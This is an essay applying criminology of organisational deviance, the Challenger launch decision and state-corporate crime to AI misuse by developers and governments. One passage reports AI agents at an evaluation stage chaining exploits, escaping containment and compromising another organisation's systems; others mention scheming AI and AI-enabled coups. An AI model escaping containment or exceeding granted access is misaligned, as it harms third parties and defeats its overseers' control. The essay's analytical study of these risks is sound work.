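# Organisational deviance as a threat model for AI misuse by governments and firms

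## What organisational deviance is and why it matters for AI misuse

Organisational deviance is conduct by members of an organisation, in their roles and in service of its goals, that breaks the organisation's own rules, the law, or the norms of people outside it. Criminologists and sociologists have studied it since about 1940, at first mainly in companies and later in government bodies too. *Corporate and Governmental Deviance* (Ermann and Lundman, 1987) covers both. Its cases include manufacturers who conspired to fix the price of heavy electrical equipment, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from 399 poor black men with syphilis to learn what the untreated disease does.

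The same idea can describe how institutions might misuse artificial intelligence. Misuse here means harm people cause through their use of an AI system, as distinct from harm caused by a system acting against its users' intentions. A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, why, how, and what would stop them.

Most threat models for AI misuse start from an outsider such as a fraudster, a hacker or a terrorist group. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose a way for researchers to judge whether "bad actors" are likely to use a given system for a given malicious purpose. Researchers would check whether the system can do the task at all, then how well it does it, then whether anyone uses it that way in practice. The bad actor in this procedure could be a ministry or a software company, but the developer appears mainly as the party that tests the model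 before release and watches for abuse afterwards. Goldstein and Sastry do worry that staff may underplay the risks if they believe their employer wants to ship a product. An organisational threat model goes further and treats the developer, its corporate customers and state agencies as possible misusers themselves. This changes which safeguards are useful, because a developer's monitoring of its users is poor protection against misuse by the developer itself.

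### Crime, mistake and theft from the employer

The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland started this field by arguing that criminologists were working from a biased sample. Less than two percent of the people sent to prison in a year came from the upper class, and criminologists had inferred that poverty, or the conditions that go with it, caused crime. In *White-Collar Criminality*, Sutherland (1940) replied that the records left out nearly everything that businessmen and professionals did wrong. Their cases went to boards and commissions, which usually issued a warning or an order to stop, rather than to the police and criminal courts that handled the poor. Sutherland's own figures were patchy (one official had reported violations of law in 75 percent of the banks examined over three months). He offered them as illustrations, not as proof of how common such crime was, and his argument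 about the sample does not depend on them.

Research on AI misuse could repeat the error. Goldstein and Sastry list the ways of observing misuse in the real world: monitoring by providers' trust and safety teams, investigations by journalists and open-source researchers, and databases of incidents. A provider's monitoring catches misuse by customers, but it is much less likely to record what the provider does with its own model, or what an agency does with a system it runs on its own machines. A tally of known cases would therefore overrepresent lone offenders even if institutions did a large share of the harm. This gap in monitoring is a reason to distrust the tally, but it does not show that institutional cases exist.

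Sutherland's definition of white-collar crime became standard. The *Crime* entry in the International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences (2001) gives it as crime by "a person of respectability and high social status" in the course of that person's occupation. The entry adds that scholars disputed the concept for most of a century and proposed many rival terms. Two features of Sutherland's definition matter for AI.

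Sutherland tied the concept of white-collar crime to the criminal law. Because so many offenders of high standing were never tried, Sutherland asked whether a conviction could reasonably have been expected if someone had brought the case. This test covers more than convicted offenders, but it is still narrower than deviance, which also includes breaches of an organisation's own rules and of outside norms. The wider concept is needed because, as Sutherland also pointed out, powerful people have a lot of influence over what the law forbids. Members of Congress introduced 140 bills on pure food and drugs between 1879 and 1906, and all of them failed, which Sutherland attributed to the importance of the people they would have affected. When a technology is new and its makers are rich, conduct may be legal only because nobody has yet managed to pass a law against it.

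The other feature is that the definition depends on who commits the offence, regardless of who benefits, so it covers both a bank officer who embezzles and a company that lies to its investors. Later criminologists separated the two, calling the first occupational crime and the second corporate or organisational crime. Only the second is organisational deviance. The distinction matters in practice, and Sutherland had already seen why. Embezzlement is usually theft from an employer, employers are well placed to shape the law, and laws against embezzlement arrived long before laws to protect investors and consumers. A firm has the money, access to evidence and motive to pursue an employee who steals from it, but it lacks that motive when it gains from the wrongdoing.

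Management researchers mostly use "employee deviance" to mean rule-breaking that hurts the employer, which causes some confusion. *Organization-discouraged or encouraged employee deviate behavior* divides such conduct into what an organisation's unspoken norms discourage and what they encourage. The encouraged kind is the relevant one here, and not all of it is harmful. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called rule-breaking that helps an organisation function "functional illegality", and *Scaling the social dynamics of useful rule breaking* notes that work-to-rule is a strike tactic. Many workplaces would come to a halt if staff did only what the rulebook said. Deviance therefore becomes misuse only when the use of an AI system harms someone.

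Honest mistakes are harder to separate from organisational deviance. In 1999 the American sociologist Diane Vaughan divided the ways in which organisations harm the public into mistake, misconduct and disaster. She argued that all three arise from an organisation's environment, its structure, how its members think, and what they choose. Her general definition of organisational deviance from that year covers any event or activity in an organisation that departs from its design goals or from normative standards and turns out badly. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, uses the same words to define organisation failure, which is perhaps the better label, since the definition includes plain error. Misconduct is narrower. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) discusses it as people acting in their organisational roles and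 violating laws and rules to attain the organisation's goals. Examples include police departments that break the law to make arrests and governments that break it to secure power. Disaster describes the size of the result rather than a third kind of conduct, and either a mistake or misconduct can lead to one.

Vaughan's best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after managers at NASA, the US space agency, went ahead with a launch over engineers' objections. A presidential commission reported production pressure and broken rules, and Vaughan took up the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she chose the three most controversial rule violations for close study and, in the thirteenth month of the project, found that the actions had followed NASA's rules. People inside NASA had seen the actions as compliant,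 though outsiders saw them as violations. She rejected her hypothesis and eventually concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

A clerk who loads the wrong file and stops a thousand people's benefits has made a mistake. If managers learn of the error and leave it uncorrected because fixing it would make them miss a target, the agency's conduct becomes deviant. Deviance can also occur without anyone knowing everything involved. Vaughan noted in 1998 that division of labour can turn individually legitimate acts into a violation without some participants ever knowing of it.

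The *Challenger* accident also differs from AI misuse in ways that limit how far this research applies. The accident killed NASA's own crew and set back its programme. The harm from misuse typically falls on others, and the organisation may be getting what it wanted. A theory of why organisations make mistakes does not necessarily explain why they harm people deliberately or tolerate harm that benefits them.

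### Three invented cases

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer copies the credentials for an unreleased model and sells access to a criminal group. The engineer has broken the company's rules and the law, and could do so only because of the job. This is the AI version of embezzlement rather than organisational deviance, because the sale enriches the engineer at the employer's expense. The ordinary remedies (vetting, access logs, prosecution) suit it. It would become organisational deviance if the engineer's manager discovered the sale, noticed that the buyer was also a large customer, and let the access continue to keep the account, because the conduct would then serve the company's goals.

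Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to read claimants' messages and cut off anyone it scores as dishonest. The agency's lawyers approved the programme in writing, but thousands of honest people lose income they have a right to. The agency has broken none of its own rules. It is unclear whether it has broken the law, and the lawyers' approval does not settle this because they are an interested party. If a court would probably find the programme unlawful, the case meets Sutherland's test. If the law permits the programme, it can count as deviant only by an outside norm, such as professional ethics or human rights.

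Calling an organisation deviant requires deciding whose norms count. *Corporate Deviance* (Ermann and Lundman, 1982) treats the label as the product of a process involving accusers, the corporation and audiences. This seems right as a description of how scandals unfold, but as a definition it would be useless for prevention, because nothing would be deviant until the accusers had won over an audience, and a threat model has to work before then. A definition can also be too broad, if "outside norms" covers anything a critic dislikes. A workable rule is to name the norm, show that it existed when the organisation acted, and show that it applied to the organisation whether or not the organisation agreed. The benefits agency's conduct clearly counts as deviant under this rule, since its critics did not invent the duty not to take away people's income on unreliable evidence.

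In the third and most awkward case, a developer has published a safety policy that bars it from releasing models above a certain level of danger without a particular safeguard. The safeguard is running late and a rival is about to launch. The developer loosens the requirement, publishes the revised policy, releases the model and complies with the new text in full. It has broken none of its own rules, and perhaps no law. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that drift in organisations works through rule-following more than rule-breaking, and that AI developers define, conduct and enforce the policies meant to constrain them. On that view, the developer's compliance with its revised policy gives no assurance that it has not drifted.

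A developer can have good reasons to loosen its safety policy. Safety policies are early attempts, so some of their requirements will prove pointless, and a company that could only ever tighten its policy would be slow to promise anything. Loosening a policy is therefore deviance only if the new version falls below a norm that the developer did not write: a statute, a commitment it made to others, or a standard of care that competent people outside the company accept. For much of AI development no such standard exists yet, and then the definition cannot decide the case. An observer can still compare the release with both the old policy and the new one, and ask what the developer learned about the risk between the two. If it learned only when a rival would launch, it needs to justify the change by more than its compliance with the new policy.

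### The threat model in five premises

The case for treating organisational deviance as a threat model for AI misuse rests on five claims.

1. A few firms and governments control the most capable AI systems, including versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets.
2. Legitimate organisations come to break norms even when ordinary, decent people staff them. One route is the normalisation of deviance, the process by which a departure from a norm comes to count as acceptable because nothing bad has followed from it.
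3. Firms and states can enable each other's wrongdoing, a pattern that criminologists study as state-corporate crime.
4. AI removes frictions that used to stop wrongdoing, above all the need for many people to go along with it. A coup in which AI systems do the work of reluctant soldiers and officials is the extreme case.
5. Present controls, inside organisations and outside them, do not make up the difference.

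The argument depends on some premises more than others. If premise 2 were false, careful hiring would solve most of the problem. If premise 4 were false, organisations would still do wrong, but AI would give no special reason to worry about it. If premise 5 were false, someone would already be dealing with the problem. If premise 3 were false, the threat would be smaller but would still exist, since a firm or an agency can do a good deal of damage alone. Premise 1 determines whether these organisations matter more than lone criminals.

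### Who holds the most capable systems

The most secure of the several claims in Premise 1 is that frontier AI development is concentrated in a few firms. Barkett and colleagues describe the commercial race as one among a handful of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most advanced models. They argue that outsiders do not catch up in understanding because the expertise needed to evaluate these systems comes from building them. They assert that this gap is widening but do not measure it. How much concentration matters also depends on how long a lead lasts. If anyone can get an equivalent model six months later, the leading firms' advantage is temporary, and it may or may not last long enough for them to do something irreversible.

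Developers use their best systems themselves before anyone else can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Every model exists inside its developer first, so the report focuses on how far ahead of released systems internal ones could get, and for how long. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour that these companies have, so a company whose model can do part of their work gains by using it to improve the next model. The gains compound, and the leading company's advantage grows. Such a company also has a motive to release less externally, so as not to hand its advantage to competitors. Stix and colleagues conclude that some of the most advanced systems may only ever be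 used inside the companies that built them.

Their evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI systems in 2024, and internal use at the leading developers has grown since. The second half, that developers would hold back their best models altogether, was a forecast based on incentives and on predictions by chief executives who have an interest in sounding confident. Stix and colleagues also quote the International AI Safety Report as saying that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". They analyse only two dangers, loss of control over a scheming AI and the undetected accumulation of power, and leave out most other forms of misuse.

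They wrote in 2025 that companies could plausibly be running internal systems with incomplete guardrails, but that there was no public evidence either way. The evidence on how developers test their models is firmer. Goldstein and Sastry describe testers who deliberately train a model to do something dangerous, reasoning that a model which fails even then is unlikely to manage it by default. The method is sensible, but a developer that uses it has deliberately made a less restrained version of its own model. In-house systems can also be very capable. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents at the evaluation stage chained exploits together, escaped their containment and compromised another organisation's live infrastructure. That was a failure of control, not misuse, but a system that can do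 this without being asked could presumably do it on request. For the threat model, how many people inside a developer can make such a request, and who would notice, matters more than whether the system exists.

The weakest part of premise 1 concerns governments. Stix and colleagues say that many of their concerns would remain the same if AI companies merged with future government projects or came under partial state control, but they mention this only as a possibility. For now, it is easier to defend the weaker premise that governments can buy, commission or compel access to systems that firms have built. A government that wanted the most capable AI for a harmful programme would then usually need a developer to supply it, or at least not to ask what it was for.

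## Normalisation of deviance: how broken rules become routine

Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance is the most detailed support for premise 2, that organisations of decent people come to break norms. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which sets out the theory, follows a single fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets over nearly a decade.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

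The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was supposed to hold in the burning gas, the secondary ring was a backup, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep the gas away from both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) concluded that *Challenger* was lost because the seals failed in one of these joints, low on the right-hand booster.

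The anomaly first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected gas to touch the rings, but the Commission found that the top-level review before the next flight did not cover the damage.

Erosion returned to these joints in February 1984, and this time engineers analysed it. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal. Because of this margin of about 5 percent, NASA accepted that some erosion might occur and flew again in April. Vaughan found that the same sequence preceded many launches. Engineers treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and the decision became a precedent when the next flight returned safely.

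The range of accepted damage then widened. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Commission that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal. Marshall responded by imposing a formal launch constraint, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He agreed when a commissioner suggested that NASA had accepted more erosion for flight as its experience of erosion grew.

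One of the remedies, a higher-pressure leak test, probably made the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians checked the joints for leaks by pumping in air, which could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas through to the rings. When they tested at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, the joints between segments showed one anomaly in nine flights. At 200 pounds, more than half of the missions had one. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing at all. That choice was defensible, and the case is instructive partly because there was an argument for each decision.

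By the evening of 27 January 1986, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to stop the launch. The forecast for the next morning was below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching if the joints were colder than 53°F. On a conference call, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that NASA had flown 24 times under its existing criteria, and that a new temperature limit might prevent a launch until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked for half an hour, and came back recommending launch.

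Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, told the Commission that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas in reviews they normally had to prove it safe. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified to the same reversal and admitted that he had not noticed it until days later. The reversal probably decided the outcome, because there was too little data on cold joints for either side to prove its case.

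### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Production pressure is the pressure to meet schedules, stay within budget or keep up with rivals, and it makes caution harder. At NASA it began at the start of the shuttle programme, when the White House and Congress cut the budget and made efficiency the measure of success. NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to protect their funding.

The pressure affected what people paid attention to. A booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took up far more of the working day than O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas an eroded ring had no serious economic consequence. Another described a launch rate so high that staff could barely keep the paperwork straight. Nobody had to tell these people to neglect the seals. Managers and engineers had trained in the same profession, and both saw compromise between cost, schedule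 and safety as a normal part of the job.

NASA could still delay launches under production pressure. It had already postponed this *Challenger* launch three times and the launch before it seven times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay. Vaughan takes this as evidence against the view that NASA was a reckless, macho agency. The delays also suggest that the pressure worked mainly by raising the standard of evidence for a delay, which is harder to notice than an order to launch.

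Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and hierarchy keep important information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it on purpose. NASA's pre-launch reviews went up through four levels. Engineers at the lowest level might argue for a day over thick packages of charts, while the top level got two pages and ten minutes. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall produced an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The Commission found that by the top review, the analysis had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Part of the chart's justification for flying was a backup ring that NASA had officially stopped counting on in December 1982.

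Normalisation and secrecy also reinforced each other. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme two levels above Thiokol, testified that every project had to log its flight anomalies and report them to his office. The booster project no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich received no reports of it.

It is less clear whether all of this was innocent. Late on the night before the launch, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich to warn that NASA might lose some parachutes in rough seas. They did not mention the long argument with Thiokol that had just ended. Mulloy said that his own level had resolved the matter and that no launch rule required him to pass it on. The Commission was troubled by what it saw as a tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems internal. The call is consistent with both accounts, because a manager would leave out the argument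 whether he honestly thought the issue was closed or wanted it to stay closed.

### What 24 successful flights could show

Mulloy's point about 24 earlier flights sounds like strong evidence. Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^24. The largest *p* that such a record leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

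(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

Twenty-four successes are therefore compatible with a failure chance as high as about 12 percent per flight. A shuttle with a 3 percent chance of disaster per flight would complete 24 flights safely about half the time. The 24th success lowered the upper limit only from 12.2 to 11.7 percent, and it would take 299 flights without a loss to bring it below 1 percent. People inside an organisation are unlikely to see the evidence this way, because every safe return looks like further confirmation that flying is safe.

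The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but the Commission put the joint temperature on *Challenger*'s last flight at 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous low.

NASA had better evidence than a count of safe returns, because crews recovered the boosters and engineers could inspect the rings. On the last night the participants looked at flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern, since one had flown at 53°F and another at 75°F. They left out the undamaged flights. With those included, only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, a split that lopsided would turn up less than once in 200 tries. (This overstates the case a little, because the dividing line comes from looking at the data.)

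The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the record in 1989, fitting models that related ring damage to temperature. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect and estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, against about 2 percent at 60°F. The 13 percent is an estimate for one cold morning, and it is only by coincidence close to the 12 percent above, which is the worst average that the earlier flights could not rule out. The estimate for 31°F also extrapolates to a temperature well below that of any earlier NASA flight. Still, the engineers could have made the simple comparison that night with the numbers they already had. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he had no data to do it with.

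### The dispute over the launch decision

Vaughan's argument that the launch was conformity rather than misconduct rests partly on how NASA used certain terms. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls reading an exchange in which a commissioner misunderstood a NASA manager's terms. Commissioners took "waiving" a constraint to mean ignoring it, for example, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that recorded an exception after extra review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge the remaining risk of each part.

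Two other findings are more important. The engineers who opposed the launch had written the analyses that accepted erosion on earlier flights, which is hard to reconcile with a long struggle between careful engineers and reckless managers. Of the 15 working engineers on the conference call, the Commission heard from only the seven who had opposed launching.

Other parts of the record fit Vaughan's account less well. Vaughan shows that the Commission misreported a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, who had called it unacceptable to leave the joint unchanged and had listed changes that would fix it. But the Commission also found that Ray drafted a memo in January 1979 calling Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan reads "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's July 1985 warning as an official category that NASA applied to more than 700 parts. But in the same memo Boisjoly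 describes an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not official terminology.

The claim that NASA broke no rules is also open to doubt. The Commission cited a written requirement that Marshall report launch constraints to the next level of management, which Marshall did not do. People at NASA may have understood that requirement differently too, but that would need evidence. Boisjoly himself objected that the book made the engineers "sound like puppets".

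Those who think managers knowingly overrode their engineers rely mostly on evidence from the night before the launch. During the break in the call, Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. The Commission concluded that they reversed Thiokol's position "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view as that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but these are two very different accusations. The testimony establishes that the managers knew they were overruling engineers, but not that they thought the crew was in serious danger.

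There are some reasons to think they did not. Mason recalled that the discussion centred on tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion seen in a joint between segments. Hardy was dismayed, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The immediate gain from launching was also small, because Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, although a permanent limit of 53°F would have been a bigger problem for NASA. An amoral calculator, an organisation that breaks rules whenever it expects to gain more than it loses, would therefore have launched only if it thought the risk was slight. Vaughan's theory explains how people could come to believe that it was.

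The criminologist Ronald Kramer attributed the Challenger explosion to the relationship between NASA and Thiokol. *State-Corporate Crime and Criminological Inquiry*, by Michalowski and Kramer, treats it as the joint product of a state agency and a private company, with the state taking the lead. The history of the contract supports this. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification. NASA chose the company mainly because it was cheapest, and selection officials considered the technical faults easy to correct. In July 1985 Boisjoly was warning colleagues that NASA might give the work to a competitor. On the night before the launch, neither side would decide alone. Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's recommendation, and Thiokol changed its recommendation after NASA objected.

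The label "state-corporate crime" is a weakness in Kramer's reading of *Challenger*. Michalowski and Kramer define the term to include socially injurious acts that break no law, so applying it does not show that anyone committed an offence. But Kramer's reading helps explain who had power over whom, which Vaughan's emphasis on shared culture tends to hide.

On balance, Vaughan better explains the years before the launch, when engineers and managers accepted the damage together. Her explanation fits the night before the launch less well, because several engineers saw the danger and said so. Culture may explain why their warnings sounded weak, but Thiokol's dependence on NASA helps explain why its managers gave way.

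The dispute matters for prevention because, if bad managers were the cause, NASA could have fixed the problem by replacing them. Vaughan argued in 1996 that new people in the same positions would face the same forces, and predicted another accident. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart after a piece of foam struck its wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on *Challenger*. This supports the theory, but the evidence is limited. The shuttle was dangerous enough that a prediction with no date was fairly likely to come true, and the investigating board had recruited Vaughan to help.

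### The problem of studying only disasters

One case cannot show that normalisation is common. A 2023 systematic review by Sedlar and colleagues covered 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues, who draw on the review in their argument about AI, report that it found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector. That is good evidence that the process is not peculiar to NASA, but it does not show how often it occurs. Researchers who look for normalised deviance in an industry will probably find some, and a review of their studies cannot show how many organisations accept anomalies and come to no harm.

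Selecting cases by their outcome makes this worse. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that such cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents only because a shuttle had been lost and a presidential commission had the power to demand them. Organisations that drifted for years without an accident, or drifted and then corrected themselves, leave no such archive. Studying only the failures repeats the mistake that participants made on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, when they compared damaged flights only with one another.

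NASA supplies part of the missing comparison. Its engineers wrote "acceptable risk" on the charts for parts throughout the shuttle, and most of those parts never caused the loss of a shuttle. Competent engineers accept anomalies after analysis in any experimental machine, and from the inside this can look exactly like normalised deviance. Vaughan even calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies part of all change. If she is right, finding it in an organisation shows very little by itself.

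The better evidence is how people respond when an analysis fails. The astronaut Sally Ride, another commissioner, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint, where the ring lost 0.171 inches, should have cast doubt on the similar prediction for the joints between segments. Mulloy answered that Marshall had traced the failure to a leak test at too low a pressure, and that the joints between segments were already tested at a higher pressure. That explanation allowed NASA to keep flying.

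### From safety margins to limits on use

The threat model needs the theory to apply to more than accidents, and Vaughan thinks it does. The forces behind the *Challenger* launch matched those in Vaughan's 1983 theory of corporate crime, in which competition and scarcity create pressure to break rules, the organisation's structure creates opportunities, and regulators fail to deter. Vaughan also argues that normalisation helps explain why respectable employees take part in misconduct, because people may not see the harm in conduct that fits the local culture. This is plausible, but similar causes do not prove a similar process. Vaughan cites two books on obedience and atrocity, one by Hannah Arendt and one by Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, and notes that neither traces the process step by step. It is still unclear whether limits on permitted use erode as safety margins do.

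Bans on using an AI system for some purpose may hold better than engineering safety margins. Engineers are right to revise a safety margin when they learn more, because it is an estimate. A ban usually rests on law or morality, so a year without complaints doesn't justify relaxing it. People may therefore notice when they cross such a limit, whereas NASA's engineers did not.

But there is also reason to expect them to erode further, because harm from misuse can go unreported. NASA could not have overlooked the loss of a shuttle, so its 24 safe flights were 24 real observations. People outside the organisation who are harmed by misuse may not know that an AI system was involved or whom to tell. Two years without a complaint might therefore contain no information, but an organisation can still treat them as a clean record.

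A limit on AI use could erode much as the margin on the O-rings did. Suppose a tax authority uses a language model to summarise files, and its rules forbid using the model to choose whom to investigate. During a backlog, a team leader lets staff start with the files that the model marks as unusual. The authority's lawyers approve, since a person still opens every case. Revenue rises and nobody complains to the team. A year later the model is scoring files instead of just marking them, and soon staff investigate everyone above a certain score. When an analyst proposes to stop, managers ask for proof that the scores are wrong. The people under investigation appeal one at a time to another office, which sees no pattern.

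Now suppose that, shortly before an election, a minister orders the same authority to use the model to search its files for anything that would embarrass opposition candidates. No series of smaller breaches has led up to this order, and no official could mistake it for ordinary tax work. The officials might still obey out of fear, loyalty or ambition, but the normalisation of deviance would not explain their obedience. The theory applies where people can cross a limit in steps small enough that each one resembles the last.

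## State-corporate crime: wrongdoing by governments and firms together

A minister who wants a tax authority to search its files for damaging information about opponents needs obedient officials. If the authority rents its language model from a private company, the minister may also need that company's help, or at least its silence. Research on state-corporate crime examines such dealings and is the main support for premise 3, that firms and states can enable each other's wrongdoing.

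### How the definition changed

Until about 1990, criminologists mostly studied corporate crime and state crime separately. While working on the *Challenger* disaster, Ronald Kramer found that neither body of research described well how an agency and a contractor could jointly cause a disaster. Michalowski and Kramer recall choosing the name "state-corporate crime" at a conference in 1989. In a joint paper the next year, they applied it to illegal or socially injurious actions that occur when a governing institution pursues a goal "in direct cooperation" with a business.

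That wording fits an agency and its contractor, but it fits badly where a government does harm by leaving a firm alone. In September 1991 a fire killed 25 people at a chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina. In *Fire in Hamlet*, Aulette and Michalowski (1993) described an interwoven pattern of regulatory failure by several state and federal agencies, and they changed the definition to cover it. State-corporate crime now meant illegal or socially injurious actions that result from a "mutually reinforcing interaction" between policies or practices that serve a government's goals and those that serve a firm's.

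Under the revised definition, the government and the firm no longer have to cooperate directly or even share a goal. A legislature that underfunds its safety inspectorate to attract employers and an employer that saves money on fire exits can meet the definition without communicating. This makes the concept looser. Almost every firm benefits from some public policy, so "mutually reinforcing" has to mean more than that the policy was convenient for the firm. It would be sensible to ask whether the harm would have been less likely if the state had acted differently, and whether the state's conduct served some goal of its own.

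### Who starts it and who helps

Michalowski and Kramer distinguish two forms of state-corporate crime. In one, state-initiated corporate crime, a company working for the government commits organisational deviance at the government's direction or with its tacit approval. One of their examples is the production of American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy and its contractors worked in great secrecy, outside the rules for the civilian nuclear industry, and left contamination behind.

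The words "tacit approval" matter because leaders seldom order a crime outright. Michalowski and Kramer discuss the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers and contract interrogators in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantanamo Bay. They think that probably no senior official specifically ordered torture. But the administration appointed an attorney general who had earlier drafted legal opinions justifying it, and they argue that such decisions created a climate in which interrogators could see torture as a duty.

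In state-facilitated corporate crime, regulators fail to restrain a firm, either because they collude with it or because they share goals with it that strict regulation would hinder. Michalowski and Kramer place Hamlet in this category, along with the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, an American airliner.

Lasslett (2010), in *A Critical Introduction to State-Corporate Crime*, added two forms in which a state commits the crime and a company prompts or helps it. In corporate-initiated state crime, a company uses its economic power to coerce a state into deviance. In corporate-facilitated state crime, a company supplies the means, as an arms seller might, or keeps quiet about the state's crimes because it benefits from them.

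All four could happen with AI:

- **State-initiated:** a defence ministry hires a developer to build a system that selects targets in breach of the laws of war.
- **State-facilitated:** a government ignores a developer's dangerous shortcuts because it wants the country to win a technological race.
- **Corporate-initiated:** a company that runs most of a small country's public services threatens to withdraw them unless the government hands over patients' records.
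- **Corporate-facilitated:** a developer learns from its usage logs that the police are tracking journalists with its model, and renews the contract.

A developer's silence may be the hardest of these to detect. The developer may be the only party besides the police with a record of what the police did, and it loses a customer if it reports them. Lasslett's definition also leaves a gap that a careful supplier could use. An agency with secrets will probably ask the developer not to look at the agency's logs, and a developer that agrees has nothing to report. Whether it has facilitated anything then depends on what it had reason to suspect when it signed the contract.

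### Three levels and three catalysts

In the same 1990 paper Kramer and Michalowski tried to explain these harms as well as name them. Theories of corporate crime then came in three sizes. Sutherland had argued that people learn criminal conduct, and the attitudes that make it acceptable, from the people around them. Organisation theorists blamed an excessive emphasis on goals, or faulty standard procedures. Political economists blamed the structure of capitalism. Kramer and Michalowski kept all three, as levels of a single model, and crossed them with three "catalysts for action". Motivation is the pressure to reach goals. Opportunity depends on how scarce legitimate means are and how available and attractive the illegitimate ones look. Control is whatever would stop or punish the conduct. Kramer and a colleague, David Kauzlarich, revised the grid in 1998, and its main entries, in plain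 words, are these:

| Level | Motivation | Opportunity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional environment | Competition, economic pressure, emphasis on performance | Too few legal means, blocked goals, available illegal means | Legal penalties, political pressure, media, public opinion, social movements, reactions abroad |
| Organisation | Corporate culture, goals of the firm and its units, pressure from managers | Faulty procedures, divided tasks, computing and telecommunications, normalisation of deviance | Codes of conduct, rewards, safety and quality control, internal resistance |
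| Personal interaction | Individual ambition, competitiveness, what colleagues teach one another to value | How people define the situation, whether illegal means look available and attractive | Personal morality, rationalisation, obedience, groupthink, distance from the consequences |

Vaughan's normalisation of deviance is one entry among the organisation's opportunities. This placement is reasonable, since drift makes a forbidden method available by making it look ordinary. The control column is less consistent because it lists personal morality, which restrains people, alongside obedience and groupthink, which are ways that restraint fails. An entry in that column may therefore count for or against deviance.

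In Michalowski and Kramer's model, organisational deviance becomes more likely when strong pressure, attractive illegitimate means and weak control occur together. They give the example of an ambitious person in an organisation that judges staff only by results, in a society that values results above everything. This person is more likely to go along with deviance than someone for whom one of those conditions is missing. Conditions in the society, the organisation and the individual also affect one another. Societies with strong controls tend to produce organisations with cultures of compliance, whose staff tend to develop scruples.

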